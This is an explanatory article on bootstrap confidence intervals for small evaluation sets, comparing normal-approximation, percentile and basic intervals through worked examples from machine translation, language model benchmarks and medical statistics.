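# Normal-approximation, percentile and half-width bootstrap confidence intervals on small evaluation sets

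## How resampling a test set measures uncertainty

A confidence interval is a range around a measured score that shows how far the score might be from the one a much larger test set would give. Researchers score a translation system or a language model on a limited set of items, and another set of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The bootstrap estimates the size of that difference by simulation, using only the one test set. The simulation's output can be turned into an interval in several ways, which on small test sets can disagree enough to change a conclusion.

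Small test sets are common because good items are expensive when experts have to write and check them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several well-known ones, including AIME, with 15 competition mathematics problems, and MLE Bench, with 75 machine learning contests. Most authors report no uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% gave any statistics. Bootstrapping is common among authors who do report uncertainty, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) notes, but Arawjo and Bowyer et al. both warn against the usual bootstrap intervals on sets this small.

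### The score and what it estimates

Suppose a system translates 20 sentences, a metric gives each translation a mark out of 100, and the marks average 82. This average is the observed score, written θ̂. The true score, written θ, is the average the system would get on an unlimited supply of sentences of that kind. Each sentence is a unit, and n is the number of units, here 20. In other evaluations the units are questions or whole documents.

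Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions, and estimates the average over that population. Not every evaluator wants that average. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions actually in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the broader universe of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Resampling the units is a way to study generalized accuracy, and is of little use to someone who cares only about these 20 sentences.

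A language model may also answer the same question differently on a second run. Miller splits the variance of an average score over n units into two parts, (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n, where x is the expected score on a unit and σ² is the variance of the score on that unit from run to run. In his worked example, with pass-or-fail questions whose difficulty is spread evenly over the whole range, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so two thirds of the variance comes from differences between runs. The spread of the observed scores already includes both parts, so resampling the units captures both but does not separate them.

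With an unlimited budget, an evaluator could collect thousands of fresh 20-sentence test sets, score the system on each and see how much the scores vary. The standard deviation of those scores is the standard error. Percentiles describe the variation in more detail. The 2.5th percentile is the value with 2.5% of the scores below it, and the 97.5th has 2.5% above it. A distribution is skewed when one tail is longer than the other. Marks for a good translation system may well be skewed, with most near the top of the scale and a few very low.

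For an average, a shortcut gives the standard error as approximately s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the marks in the single test set. By the central limit theorem (the CLT in the title of the paper by Bowyer and colleagues), the scatter for large n is close to a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre.

### Coverage, and the two ways to miss

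An interval from one test set either contains the true score or does not, and usually nobody can tell which. Statisticians can still judge the method that produced it by its coverage, which is the share of repeated test sets whose interval contains the true score. For a 95% interval, coverage should be 95%. People often misread this as a 95% probability that their particular interval contains the true score, but Bowyer and colleagues explain that this interpretation belongs to Bayesian credible intervals.

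Measuring coverage requires knowing the true score, so researchers choose one and simulate test sets from it. For example, in each experiment Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values of a model's true accuracy and generated 200 artificial test sets for each value at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 test sets. They then computed every type of interval they were comparing on each test set and counted how often each type contained the true accuracy used to generate the set.

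A method with 95% coverage still misses the true score on 5% of test sets. The whole interval can lie above the true score, overstating the system's performance, or below it. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) calls a 95% interval accurate only if it misses 2.5% of the time on each side, because almost every finding is ultimately one-sided. For example, a team that will release a system only if its true score is above 75 looks only at the lower end of the interval. If the team's method gives intervals that are too high on 4.5% of test sets and too low on 0.5%, two-sided coverage is still 95%, but the lower end is above the true score nearly twice as often as the 2.5% the team would expect.

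Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty*, warn that good two-sided coverage often results from substantial but opposite errors on the two sides. They compared bootstrap methods mainly on one-sided intervals, because two-sided coverage can be calculated from one-sided coverage but not the other way around.

### The bootstrap, step by step

Nobody can afford thousands of fresh test sets. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed a substitute, which is to draw the new test sets from the old one. The version in general use today goes like this:

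1. Draw n units at random from the test set, with replacement, so that the same unit can come up more than once. The result is a resample.
2. Compute the metric on the resample, exactly as on the original test set.
3. Repeat both steps B times and keep the B scores. Together they form the bootstrap distribution.

The average of the B scores is the bootstrap mean, and their standard deviation is the bootstrap standard error. The sentences must be drawn with replacement, because otherwise every resample would contain the same 20 sentences in a different order and have the same score. With replacement, any given sentence has about a 36% chance of being absent from a resample, while others appear two or three times.

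To see what comes out, suppose that 16 of the 20 translations got 90 and the other four got 50, which averages to 82. A resample may contain more than four of the bad sentences or fewer, and each extra one lowers its score by 2 points. In a case this simple, ordinary probability theory gives the whole bootstrap distribution without any simulation:

| Sentences marked 50 in the resample | Score of the resample | Share of resamples |
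|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 88 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 86 | 13.7% |
| 3 | 84 | 20.5% |
| 4 | 82 | 21.8% |
| 5 | 80 | 17.5% |
| 6 | 78 | 10.9% |
| 7 | 76 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 74 | 2.2% |
| 9 or more | 72 or less | 1.0% |

The bootstrap mean is 82 and the bootstrap standard error is 3.58. (The formula s/√n gives a slightly larger value, 3.67, because s is calculated by dividing by n − 1, while the bootstrap in effect divides by n.) The 2.5th percentile is 74 and the 97.5th is 88, so the middle 95% of the distribution extends 8 points below the observed score and 6 above. It is asymmetrical because the marks themselves are skewed. Averaging over 20 sentences reduces the skewness from −1.5 for the marks to −0.34 for the bootstrap distribution, where 0 would be symmetrical.

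To draw conclusions about sentences outside the test set, the bootstrap assumes that the sample can stand in for the population. Hesterberg calls this the plug-in principle, which means substituting an estimate for something unknown. Statisticians routinely do this with single quantities, such as a standard deviation, and the bootstrap does it with the entire population. Efron argued that if the population looked exactly like the sample, the bootstrap distribution would be exactly right. A sensible method ought to pass that test, but passing it does not guarantee much when the sample is small and looks unlike the population.

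The bootstrap uses the gaps between the resample scores and 82 to approximate the gap between 82 and θ. The bootstrap distribution centres on 82 even if the true score is 78, so Hesterberg tells teachers that the method shows how accurate an estimate is but does not produce a better one. He also advises drawing the resamples in the same way as the original sample. If the 20 sentences came from four randomly chosen documents, the document is the natural unit to resample, and treating the sentences as 20 separate draws would exaggerate how much evidence there is.

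### Averages and corpus-level metrics

The bootstrap added little for the average mark in this example, since the simpler formula s/√n gave nearly the same standard error. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for language model evaluations with a large number of questions, unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

A metric that pools counts over the whole test set, instead of averaging sentence scores, is called a corpus-level metric. Suppose we measure the share of words in a translation that also occur in a human reference translation. If all five words match in one sentence and 10 of 20 match in another, the average sentence score is 75%, but pooling the counts gives 15 matches in 25 words, or 60%. BLEU, long the most popular metric in machine translation, pools its counts of matching word sequences this way before computing a score.

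The formula s/√n does not apply to such a metric, because the score is not the mean of n unit scores. Approximate formulas can often be derived, but each metric needs its own. Hesterberg describes the same difficulty at Google. A formula for the standard error of an advertising estimate was possible in theory, but it was hard to derive and went out of date as soon as the model behind the estimate changed, so Google used the bootstrap instead.

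Machine translation researchers took up the bootstrap for this reason, and two papers set out how to do it in 2004: Koehn's *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* and Zhang and Vogel's *Measuring Confidence Intervals for the Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics*. Only step 2 of the algorithm changes. The program now pools the counts of the redrawn sentences and computes the metric from the totals. This takes little computation. Zhang and Vogel point out that most systems translate a sentence the same way whatever surrounds it, so the system needs to translate the test set only once. Their program stored the match counts for each sentence and added them up again for every resample.

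### More resamples, same test set

The evaluator can choose B, but a large B does not make up for a small n. Zhang and Vogel varied both on a Chinese–English test set of 878 sentences. For one system's BLEU score, 1,000 resamples gave an interval from 4.02% below the median to 4.40% above it. With 20,000 resamples, both figures were 4.29%, and they were the same with 100,000. When Zhang and Vogel cut the test set to a tenth of its size, the interval ran from 13.40% below the median to 13.66% above it. Doubling the number of sentences narrowed the interval by roughly 30%, about as expected if the standard error shrinks with √n.

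A larger B does reduce simulation noise, the variation between bootstrap runs on the same data. Zhang and Vogel repeated the whole procedure 5,000 times and found that the ends of the BLEU interval had a standard deviation of 0.60 percentage points at B = 100 and 0.13 at B = 2,000. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use, because the extra resamples take little computing and two people analysing the same data should not reach different answers by chance. He would use more for extreme percentiles, since it takes about 15,000 resamples to be 95% sure that the reported 2.5th percentile really lies between the 2.25th and the 2.75th.

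Beyond that point, the limit is the test set. Suppose the system scores 0 on 3% of all sentences of the relevant kind. About 54% of 20-sentence test sets will contain none of these sentences, so their resamples won't either, however many the program draws.

Efron's first bootstrap paper measured how much bootstrap estimates vary from sample to sample. He drew samples of 13 numbers from a normal distribution and used the bootstrap to estimate the expected error of the median. Over 200 samples, the estimates averaged 1.01 on his scale, close to the true value of 0.95. But their standard deviation was 0.31, so many individual estimates were too large or too small by a third. He calculated the bootstrap distributions exactly, which is equivalent to using infinitely many resamples, so all of that variation came from the data.

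Evaluators use three methods to turn the B scores into an interval. The normal-approximation interval is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors, which for the 20 sentences gives 75.0 to 89.0. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrap distribution, here 74 to 88. The half-width interval is a central score plus or minus half the length of the percentile interval, which gives 75 to 89 with 82 at the centre.

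## The normal-approximation interval

The 95% normal-approximation interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × SE_boot

where SE_boot is the bootstrap standard error. For the 20 translated sentences that is 82 ± 1.96 × 3.58, or 7.0 points either side of 82. A 90% interval uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, and a 99% interval uses 2.576.

The formula uses only the standard deviation of the B resample scores. The bootstrap distribution for the 20 sentences reaches further below 82 than above it, but the interval still extends 7.0 points each way, as it would for any set of resample scores with a standard deviation of 3.58.

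### What the formula assumes

If the observed scores θ̂ from repeated test sets follow a normal distribution centred on the true score θ, then θ̂ is within 1.96 standard errors of θ on 95% of test sets. On those test sets, the interval θ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors contains θ, so its coverage is 95%. The interval is entirely above θ on 2.5% of test sets and entirely below it on another 2.5%.

If the scores are skewed, 1.96 standard errors is too far in one direction and not far enough in the other. The metric must also be unbiased, meaning that its scores average out at θ. A plain average is unbiased, but a ratio often isn't. Hesterberg considers a statistic that is too high on average by a fifth of a standard error. A 95% interval for it would lie entirely above the true score on 3.9% of test sets and entirely below it on 1.5%, but would still contain the true score on 94.5%.

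### Averages, and metrics without a formula

For an average, anyone can work out the bootstrap standard error without simulation. A single draw picks each of the n marks with equal probability, so its variance is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by n and not by n − 1 as in s². The average of n independent draws has 1/n of the variance of one draw, so as B grows,

SE_boot → √((n − 1)/n) × s/√n

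With 20 sentences, the first factor is 0.975, which is why the bootstrap gave 3.58 and the formula 3.67. Hesterberg has an example with 10 units, the minutes of commercials in 10 half-hours of television. For these data, s/√n is 0.441, and 10,000 bootstrap resamples gave 0.416. The factor √(9/10) reduces 0.441 to 0.418, and simulation noise can account for the remaining difference.

So the bootstrap interval for an average is only slightly shorter than the ordinary one, and Hesterberg sees no practical advantage in using it. With pass-or-fail scores the difference disappears, because the textbook standard error of a proportion p, √(p(1 − p)/n), also divides by n. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies this formula to recall, the share of relevant texts that a classifier finds. If the classifier finds 264 of 300,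 recall is 0.88 and the interval is 0.843 to 0.917. Resampling the 300 texts would give the same limits, apart from simulation noise.

The bootstrap is worth the effort for metrics that, like BLEU, have no convenient formula. Anglin's main example is F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of texts flagged by the classifier that are relevant). Because F1 is not a proportion, the formula for proportions does not fit. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared interval methods on six classification metrics, including F1. The bootstrap applied to all six, while the standard formulas for proportions applied only to accuracy.

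The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, makes the same division, using s/√n for averages and the bootstrap standard error for everything else, including BLEU and F1. According to a comment in the source code, reproduced in lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, the bootstrap figure is slightly too small. The programmer considered multiplying it by √(n/(n − 1)) but could not prove that this correction was right in general, and left it out because "our samples are pretty big usually anyways". On 20 units, the correction would make the interval 2.6% longer.

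### Student's t in place of 1.96

The formula treats the standard error as known, although it is estimated from the same few units as the score. If a test set contains unusually few bad translations, the estimated standard error is too small and the interval is too narrow. A common remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. The multiplier depends on the number of degrees of freedom, n − 1, and is 2.09 for 20 units, 2.01 for 50 and 1.98 for 100. For the 20 sentences, the interval becomes 74.5 to 89.5.

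The t multiplier is exact only when the scores are normally distributed and the standard error is s/√n. Hesterberg calls this "a bit of a red herring", since real populations are never exactly normal, and recommends the multiplier because it helps in practice. He makes an exception for pass-or-fail scores, where statisticians keep 1.96 because the proportion alone determines the variance. This t interval with a bootstrap standard error differs from the "bootstrap t" interval, which computes a t statistic on every resample and takes its multipliers from those statistics.

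Soboroff (2014), in *Computing Confidence Intervals for Common IR Measures*, gives an example from search engine evaluation. Average precision measures, from 0 to 1, how well a system ranks the relevant documents for one search topic, and mean average precision is the average over topics. One system had a mean average precision of 0.2175 over 50 topics, with a standard error of 0.0343. Soboroff computes the standard error from the formula rather than by resampling, but the next step is the same. He reports a 95% interval of [0.1491, 0.2859], using the t distribution.

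Those limits lie 0.0684 from the score, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.99. The exact t value for 50 topics would give [0.1486, 0.2864], and 1.96 would give [0.1503, 0.2847]. With 50 topics, the choice of multiplier moves each limit by less than 0.002. The interval is wide with any of these multipliers, and its upper limit is nearly twice its lower limit.

### Limits outside the possible range

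The interval extends equally far above and below the estimate, so it can run past the best or worst possible score. Bowyer and colleagues found this on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, where some intervals for a model's accuracy went beyond 100%. They state that, with pass-or-fail scores, the upper limit passes 100% when the share of wrong answers is above zero but below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). With no wrong answers, the interval shrinks to a single point. On 20 questions the threshold is 16%, so the upper limit passes 100% for a model with 17, 18 or 19 right answers. On 100 questions, this happens with 97, 98 or 99 right answers.

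Other metrics have the same problem. R-bloggers' *Understanding Bootstrap Confidence Interval Output from the R boot Package* shows a normal-approximation interval of 0.525 to 1.037 for the correlation between law school admission test scores and grades, although no correlation can exceed 1. *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026), a study of how well laboratories agree in their measurements, reports an interval for a variance with a lower limit of −0.246, even though a variance can't be negative.

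NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors not to print symmetric error bars that include impossible values, such as negative error rates. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, quotes the rule and asks who it helps. He sees it as one of many arbitrary statistical rules that researchers follow to get approval. An author can satisfy it simply by cutting the interval off at 100%, which doesn't change its coverage because no true score lies above 100%.

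The error in the lower limit is more serious. A model with 19 right answers out of 20 gets an interval of 85.4% to 104.6%, which excludes 80% by more than five points. But a model with a true accuracy of 80% would get at least 19 right on about 7% of test sets of this size, which is too often to rule out 80%.

### The answer depends on the scale

Hesterberg uses medical data to demonstrate a second defect. Of 3,338 people with high blood pressure, 55 developed cardiovascular disease, compared with 21 of 2,676 people with low blood pressure. The relative risk, the first rate divided by the second, is 2.10. The bootstrap standard error is 0.616, which gives a 95% interval of (0.893, 3.306). The interval includes 1, the relative risk if the two rates were equal, so by the usual standard the data do not establish a difference.

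Many analysts would take the logarithm of the relative risk first. The logarithm of 2.10 is 0.742, its bootstrap standard error is 0.2625, and the interval is (0.227, 1.256). No difference corresponds to 0 on this scale, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The interval excludes 0, so the same method applied to the same people now gives the opposite conclusion. Converted back to relative risks, the limits are about 1.25 and 3.51.

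The two intervals disagree because a distribution cannot be symmetrical on both the original and log scales. The bootstrap distribution of the relative risk has a long right tail, and the distribution of its logarithm is less skewed. The formula's assumptions are therefore closer to the truth on the log scale, which makes that interval more trustworthy. Hesterberg worries that analysts can choose whichever scale gives the answer they want. They can avoid this by choosing the scale before seeing the results.

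The normal-approximation interval can depend on the scale used to compute it. This affects perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text and is the exponential of an average. Suppose the average is 3.0 with a standard error of 0.2. Computing the interval for the average and then converting its endpoints to perplexity gives 13.6 to 29.7. Bootstrapping the perplexity itself gives a standard error of about 4.1 and an interval of roughly 12.0 to 28.2. Switching from accuracy to error rate, or from fractions to percentages, doesn't cause this problem because it only flips or stretches the scale.

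The relative-risk data also show that the centre of the interval matters. The bootstrap mean is 2.207, which is 0.107 above the observed value. Some software, including an R function described in R Documentation's *ci.booted*, centres the interval on the bootstrap mean, which would move the lower limit from 0.89 to 1.00. Hesterberg advises against this, because if the statistic is biased upwards, the bootstrap mean has about twice the bias. R's widely used boot package, described in R Documentation's *Normal Approximation Confidence Intervals*, instead subtracts the estimated bias from the observed value, which would put the lower limit at 0.79. Hesterberg generally doesn't make this correction either, because bias estimates can be very noisy. For a plain average, the choice of centre doesn't matter, because the bootstrap mean equals the observed score apart from simulation noise.

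### Why people still use it

Statisticians call any interval defined as "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" a standard interval. DiCiccio and Efron, who favoured more elaborate bootstrap methods, wrote that if such intervals "were invented today, they might not be publishable." Dalitz (2018), in *Construction of Confidence Intervals*, finds the remark somewhat misleading. DiCiccio and Efron based their case on how quickly the errors shrink as n grows. Dalitz replies that the methods hardly differ when n is large, and that the bootstrap intervals he tested did worse than the classic ones when n was small. His point supports using good formulas where they exist, but it does not help much with F1 or BLEU.

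The interval is easy to report because it needs only one number besides the score. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, so that readers can calculate the interval themselves and compare models. One of his fictional models scores 83.6% (3.2%) on a coding test of 164 questions, which gives a 95% interval of 77.3% to 89.9%. If another model scores 86.7% (3.0%), the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.0²) = 4.4 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −11.7 to +5.5 points. This calculation assumes that the two scores vary independently. Models tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, which usually makes the true uncertainty smaller, but calculating it requires the correlation between their scores.

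Readers need to know whether the number after a ± sign is a standard error or the half-width of an interval. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, puts bootstrap standard errors from 1,000 resamples after the ± sign and labels them. With a standard error after the sign, 0.45 ± 0.003 means a 95% interval of 0.444 to 0.456. A reader who mistook the standard error for the half-width would think the result about twice as precise as it is.

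The method also needs fewer resamples than the percentile interval, because a standard deviation uses all B resampled scores, while the 2.5th percentile of 1,000 scores depends on roughly the lowest 25. Simulation adds a relative error of about 1/√(2B) to the bootstrap standard error, or 2.2% with 1,000 resamples. For the 20 sentences, that error would typically move each limit by 0.16 points. With 200 resamples, it would typically move each limit by only 0.35 points.

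Efron and Tibshirani suggested in 1993 that 200 resamples, or even 25, were enough for a standard error, compared with 1,000 for a confidence interval. By Hesterberg's stricter standard, the t interval with a bootstrap standard error needs about 5,000 resamples, and the percentile interval needs 15,000. The difference matters when a metric takes minutes to recompute, but either number is practical for most metrics.

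## The percentile interval

A program computes a 95% percentile interval directly from the B resample scores. It sorts them, discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%, and reports the lowest and highest scores that remain. For a 90% interval, it discards 5% at each end. The 95% interval for the 20 translated sentences is 74 to 88. Possible scores in that example are 2 points apart, so each cutoff falls within a group of identical scores. The interval includes the whole of both groups and therefore holds about 98% of the bootstrap distribution.

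With B = 1,000, Koehn drops 25 scores at each end and keeps ranks 26 to 975. Other programs cut in slightly different places, because the 2.5th percentile of 1,000 scores falls between the 25th and the 26th. mlpaper, a Python package for reporting machine learning results, rounds outward to ranks 25 and 976. Hesterberg's R package interpolates at rank 0.025 × (B + 1), or 25.025 for the lower limit. With B = 9,999, the default in SciPy's *bootstrap*, Hesterberg's rule gives the 250th and 9,750th scores. André and colleagues explain that 9,999 is used so that each limit can be an actual resample score and not an average of two. In *Interpreting BLEU/NIST Scores*, Zhang, Vogel and Waibel added the observed score to 1,999 resample scores to get 2,000.

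The exact choice of rank matters little. If the bootstrap distribution is roughly normal and B is 1,000, moving a limit by one rank changes it by about 0.02 standard errors, a fifth of the change caused by simulation noise.

### Range, shape and scale

Each limit is a score computed on some resample, or lies between two such scores, so the interval cannot include an accuracy above 100% or a negative variance. Efron and Tibshirani call this the range-preserving property in *An Introduction to the Bootstrap*. For the earlier model with 19 right answers out of 20, the percentile interval runs from 85% to 100%. The upper limit is now a possible accuracy, but the lower limit has hardly changed and still excludes a true accuracy of 80%.

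The interval can also be lopsided, as it is for the 20 sentences, because it follows the shape of the bootstrap distribution. That shape depends on the sample, so it varies from one small test set to the next.

The percentile interval differs most clearly from the normal-approximation interval in how it responds to changes of scale. On Hesterberg's relative-risk data, the normal-approximation interval gave opposite conclusions depending on whether the analyst took logarithms first. The percentile interval is 1.31 to 3.70 for the relative risk and 0.273 to 1.31 for its logarithm, and the second pair of endpoints are the logarithms of the first. Taking logarithms does not change the order of the resample scores, so the same resamples fall at the cut-off points. Both percentile intervals exclude the value that would mean no difference.

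The limits of a percentile interval can be converted using any monotone rescaling, meaning one that never reverses direction. An evaluator can bootstrap a language model's average log-loss and convert the limits to perplexity, or bootstrap the perplexity directly, and get the same interval (interpolating between two scores can cause a tiny discrepancy). If the rescaling turns high scores into low ones, as with accuracy and error rate, the two limits swap places. The rescaling has to apply to the final score, because taking the logarithm of each sentence's score before averaging produces a different metric with a different true score.

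### Why it works

The percentile interval has no obvious justification. The bootstrap distribution shows where the scores of new test sets would fall if the population looked like the sample, but a confidence interval is supposed to show where the true score might be. Hesterberg writes that the interval "has no particular derivation—it just works", and admits that this is uncomfortable for anyone with mathematical training.

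DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, give an argument that partly explains why the percentile interval works. Suppose there is some increasing function m for which m(θ̂), the transformed observed score, is normally distributed around m(θ) with a constant standard deviation σ. On that scale, m(θ̂) ± 1.96σ is exactly the right 95% interval. If resampling reproduces this behaviour, the transformed resample scores are normal around m(θ̂) with the same σ, so their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are also m(θ̂) ± 1.96σ. Converting these limits back to the original scale gives the percentiles of the original resample scores, because m keeps the scores in order. The argument therefore requires m to exist, but computing the interval doesn't require knowing what m is.

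Statisticians do know a suitable function for the correlation coefficient. DiCiccio and Efron use an example in which measurements of 20 HIV patients before and after a year of treatment have a correlation of 0.723. If the measurements are normally distributed, the exact 90% interval is 0.47 to 0.86. The usual formula, estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, gives 0.55 to 0.90, which is too high at both ends. Applying the formula to the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the correlation, which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), and converting back gives 0.47 to 0.87. This method requires the analyst to know the right function, and for F1 or BLEU there may be no known function to use.

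Often no function works perfectly, so the metric may still be biased on the new scale, or its standard deviation may still change with the true score. DiCiccio and Efron recommend an interval called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), which estimates the size of both problems and moves the cut-off points to compensate. The adjustment can be large. When they estimated a measure of spread from the same 20 patients, using 2,000 resamples drawn from a fitted normal distribution, 1,179 of the resample scores were below the observed one. For a 90% interval, BCa used the 15.7th and 99.5th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th.

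André and colleagues found that BCa's coverage for a median got worse as the test set grew, while the percentile interval's coverage was adequate. Hesterberg notes that the percentile interval does surprisingly well for medians. With an odd number of units, the median of every resample is one of the original marks, so the bootstrap distribution is concentrated on a few values and looks nothing like the median's true sampling distribution. The percentile limits nevertheless tend to be the same marks that an exact method would give, or their neighbours.

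### The basic interval

There is a bootstrap interval with a proper derivation, and it usually does worse. Davison and Hinkley call it the basic interval, and Hesterberg calls it the reverse percentile interval. It starts from the idea that the gap between a resample score and θ̂ behaves like the gap between θ̂ and θ. If resample scores are sometimes 9 points above the observed score, then the observed score may be 9 points above the true one, and the interval should extend 9 points *down*. Working this through at both ends gives

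[2θ̂ − upper percentile, 2θ̂ − lower percentile]

which is the percentile interval reflected about the observed score.

Hesterberg's example uses the times of 23 repairs that the American telephone company Verizon had to make for a competitor's customers. Most of the times were short, but a few were very long. The average was 16.5 hours. The percentile interval is (10.1, 25.4), which extends 6.4 hours below the average and 8.9 above it. The basic interval is (7.6, 22.9), which extends 8.9 hours below and 6.4 above. The table gives both intervals for this and the earlier examples, with the normal-approximation interval for comparison.

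| Data | Observed | Normal-approximation | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark, 20 sentences | 82 | 75.0 to 89.0 | 74 to 88 | 76 to 90 |
| Accuracy, 19 of 20 right | 95% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 85% to 100% | 90% to 105% |
| Average repair time, hours | 16.5 | 8.7 to 24.3 | 10.1 to 25.4 | 7.6 to 22.9 |
| Relative risk | 2.10 | 0.89 to 3.31 | 1.31 to 3.70 | 0.50 to 2.89 |

Reflecting the percentile interval loses its useful properties. The basic interval for accuracy goes past 100%, and its lower limit of 90% is far too high for a test of 20 questions. The basic interval for the relative risk includes 1, but calculating it on the log scale and converting back gives about 1.19 to 3.35, which excludes 1.

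Hesterberg traces the problem to the derivation's starting assumption, because the size of the gap between observed and true scores usually depends on the true score. If the real average repair time were 25 hours, averages of 23 repairs would vary more than they do around 16.5, so gaps measured around 16.5 shouldn't be used to judge whether 25 is plausible. With skewed data, the basic interval extends farther on the wrong side of the estimate. Hesterberg thinks the interval is worth teaching for the reasoning behind it, but tells readers not to use it in practice.

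The derivation does hold when a metric's only flaw is a constant bias. In the earlier example, where the metric is too high on average by a fifth of a standard error, the percentile interval does even worse than the normal-approximation one. It lies entirely above the true score on 5.9% of test sets and entirely below it on 0.9%, because the observed score is biased and the resample scores are biased again relative to it. The basic interval subtracts the bias, so it misses the true score on each side at the intended rate of 2.5%.

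Real evaluation data rarely look like that. André and colleagues took the results of 19 models on each of 24 medical imaging tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set of results, and treated that distribution as the true one. For most settings, they then measured coverage on 10,000 artificial test sets of each size. The basic interval most often had the worst coverage of the bootstrap methods, and the percentile interval was the most robust across settings. The basic interval was clearly the best in only one of the 54 combinations of metric and summary they plotted. The exception, which they call unexpected, was average precision computed separately for each class and then averaged.

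### Koehn's hundred test sets

Machine translation researchers mostly learned the percentile interval from Koehn's 2004 paper, though others in the field had thought of bootstrapping before him. Koehn cites three earlier papers that hint at the method without explaining it, and Zhang, Vogel and Waibel credit the idea to Franz Och, who wrote one of them. Koehn contributed a full description of the procedure and a check against a close approximation of the truth.

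Koehn acknowledges that using resamples in place of fresh test sets is an assumption, and he defends it by testing it. The assumption is stronger than it looks, because scores on fresh test sets would be centred near the true score, while resample scores are centred near the observed score.

The system translated Spanish into English, and the text came from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. The system scored 28.9 BLEU on Koehn's 30,000 test sentences, about 900,000 words. Koehn divided them into 100 test sets of 300, spreading each set's sentences across the corpus, and computed a percentile interval from 1,000 resamples of each set. The first two intervals were 26.5 to 30.7 and 27.5 to 33.0. If 28.9 is taken as the true score, 97 of the 100 intervals contained it.

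A result of 97 successes in 100 trials is strong evidence that the method's coverage is above 90%, since coverage of 90% would produce 97 or more successes less than 1% of the time. But 100 trials are too few for finer distinctions. Coverage of 93% would produce 97 or more successes about 7% of the time, and coverage of 95% would do so about 26% of the time. Given 97 successes, an exact 95% interval for the coverage runs from 91.5% to 99.4%. Two successes above the expected 95 are therefore too few to support Koehn's remark that the 95% level is "actually 97% correct". Three misses are also too few to show whether the method errs equally in both directions. With 10,000 trials per setting, as André and colleagues used, the margin of error shrinks from about 4 points to 0.4.

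Treating 28.9 as the true score is a lesser problem, because its sampling error is only about a tenth of that of a 300-sentence score. The experiment is limited more seriously by its design, which covers one system, one metric and test sets of 300 well-spread sentences. It offers little reassurance to someone with 20 sentences, or with 300 sentences from a few documents.

Koehn also ran a larger check on comparisons between systems. For each resample, he scored two systems on the same sentences and noted which did better. He declared a system better if it won on at least 95% of resamples, which amounts to requiring that a 90% percentile interval for the difference lie entirely on one side of zero. He compared nine pairs of systems on test sets of 100 to 3,000 sentences, again using all 30,000 sentences to determine which system was really better. Systems that won on 90% to 94.9% of resamples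 were really better in 95% of 363 cases, and those that won on 80% to 89.9% were better in 88% of 520 cases.

These figures are encouraging, but they depend on the systems Koehn chose. Eight of the nine pairs differed by at least 1.5 BLEU, so a declared winner was likely to be the right one. For the ninth pair, which differed by only 0.5 BLEU, his rule picked the right winner on 7% of 100-sentence test sets, picked the wrong one on 2% and reached no conclusion on the rest. Koehn thought the wrong conclusions on test sets of this size might mean that 100 sentences were too few. But even with perfect calibration, his rule would declare a false winner between two equally good systems on about 10% of test sets, so these errors don't show that the bootstrap was failing.

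### What Zhang and Vogel measured

Zhang and Vogel used the percentile interval to measure how precise machine translation scores were, with seven Chinese–English systems, 878 sentences and 2,000 resamples. They did not test the interval's coverage. The best system had a median BLEU score of 0.240 and an interval of about 0.230 to 0.249. The worst scored 0.076, with an interval of about 0.071 to 0.081. The intervals extend roughly 4% either side of the score for the best system and nearly 7% for the worst.

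Precision also depended on the metric. For one system, the BLEU interval extended about 4.4% either way, compared with 1.6% for human ratings and 1.7% for NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more credit for rarer word sequences. A narrow interval is useful only if the metric also separates the systems. When Zhang, Vogel and Waibel put percentile intervals on the differences between systems, NIST could distinguish two systems that BLEU (0.184 against 0.180) could not.

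They also found that one system scored significantly higher than another on BLEU, 0.241 against 0.182, but human judges rated it significantly worse. No interval could have revealed this disagreement, because resampling shows how much a score depends on the choice of sentences and cannot test whether the metric measures the right thing.

Most test sentences in these evaluations came with four human reference translations, which are expensive. Zhang and Vogel reduced the number of references to measure the effect on the interval. With one reference, the BLEU interval ran from 5.2% below the median to 5.6% above it, and with four it ran from 4.4% below to 4.4% above. An extra reference made up for losing 10% to 15% of the sentences, so they concluded that money was better spent on more sentences with fewer references.

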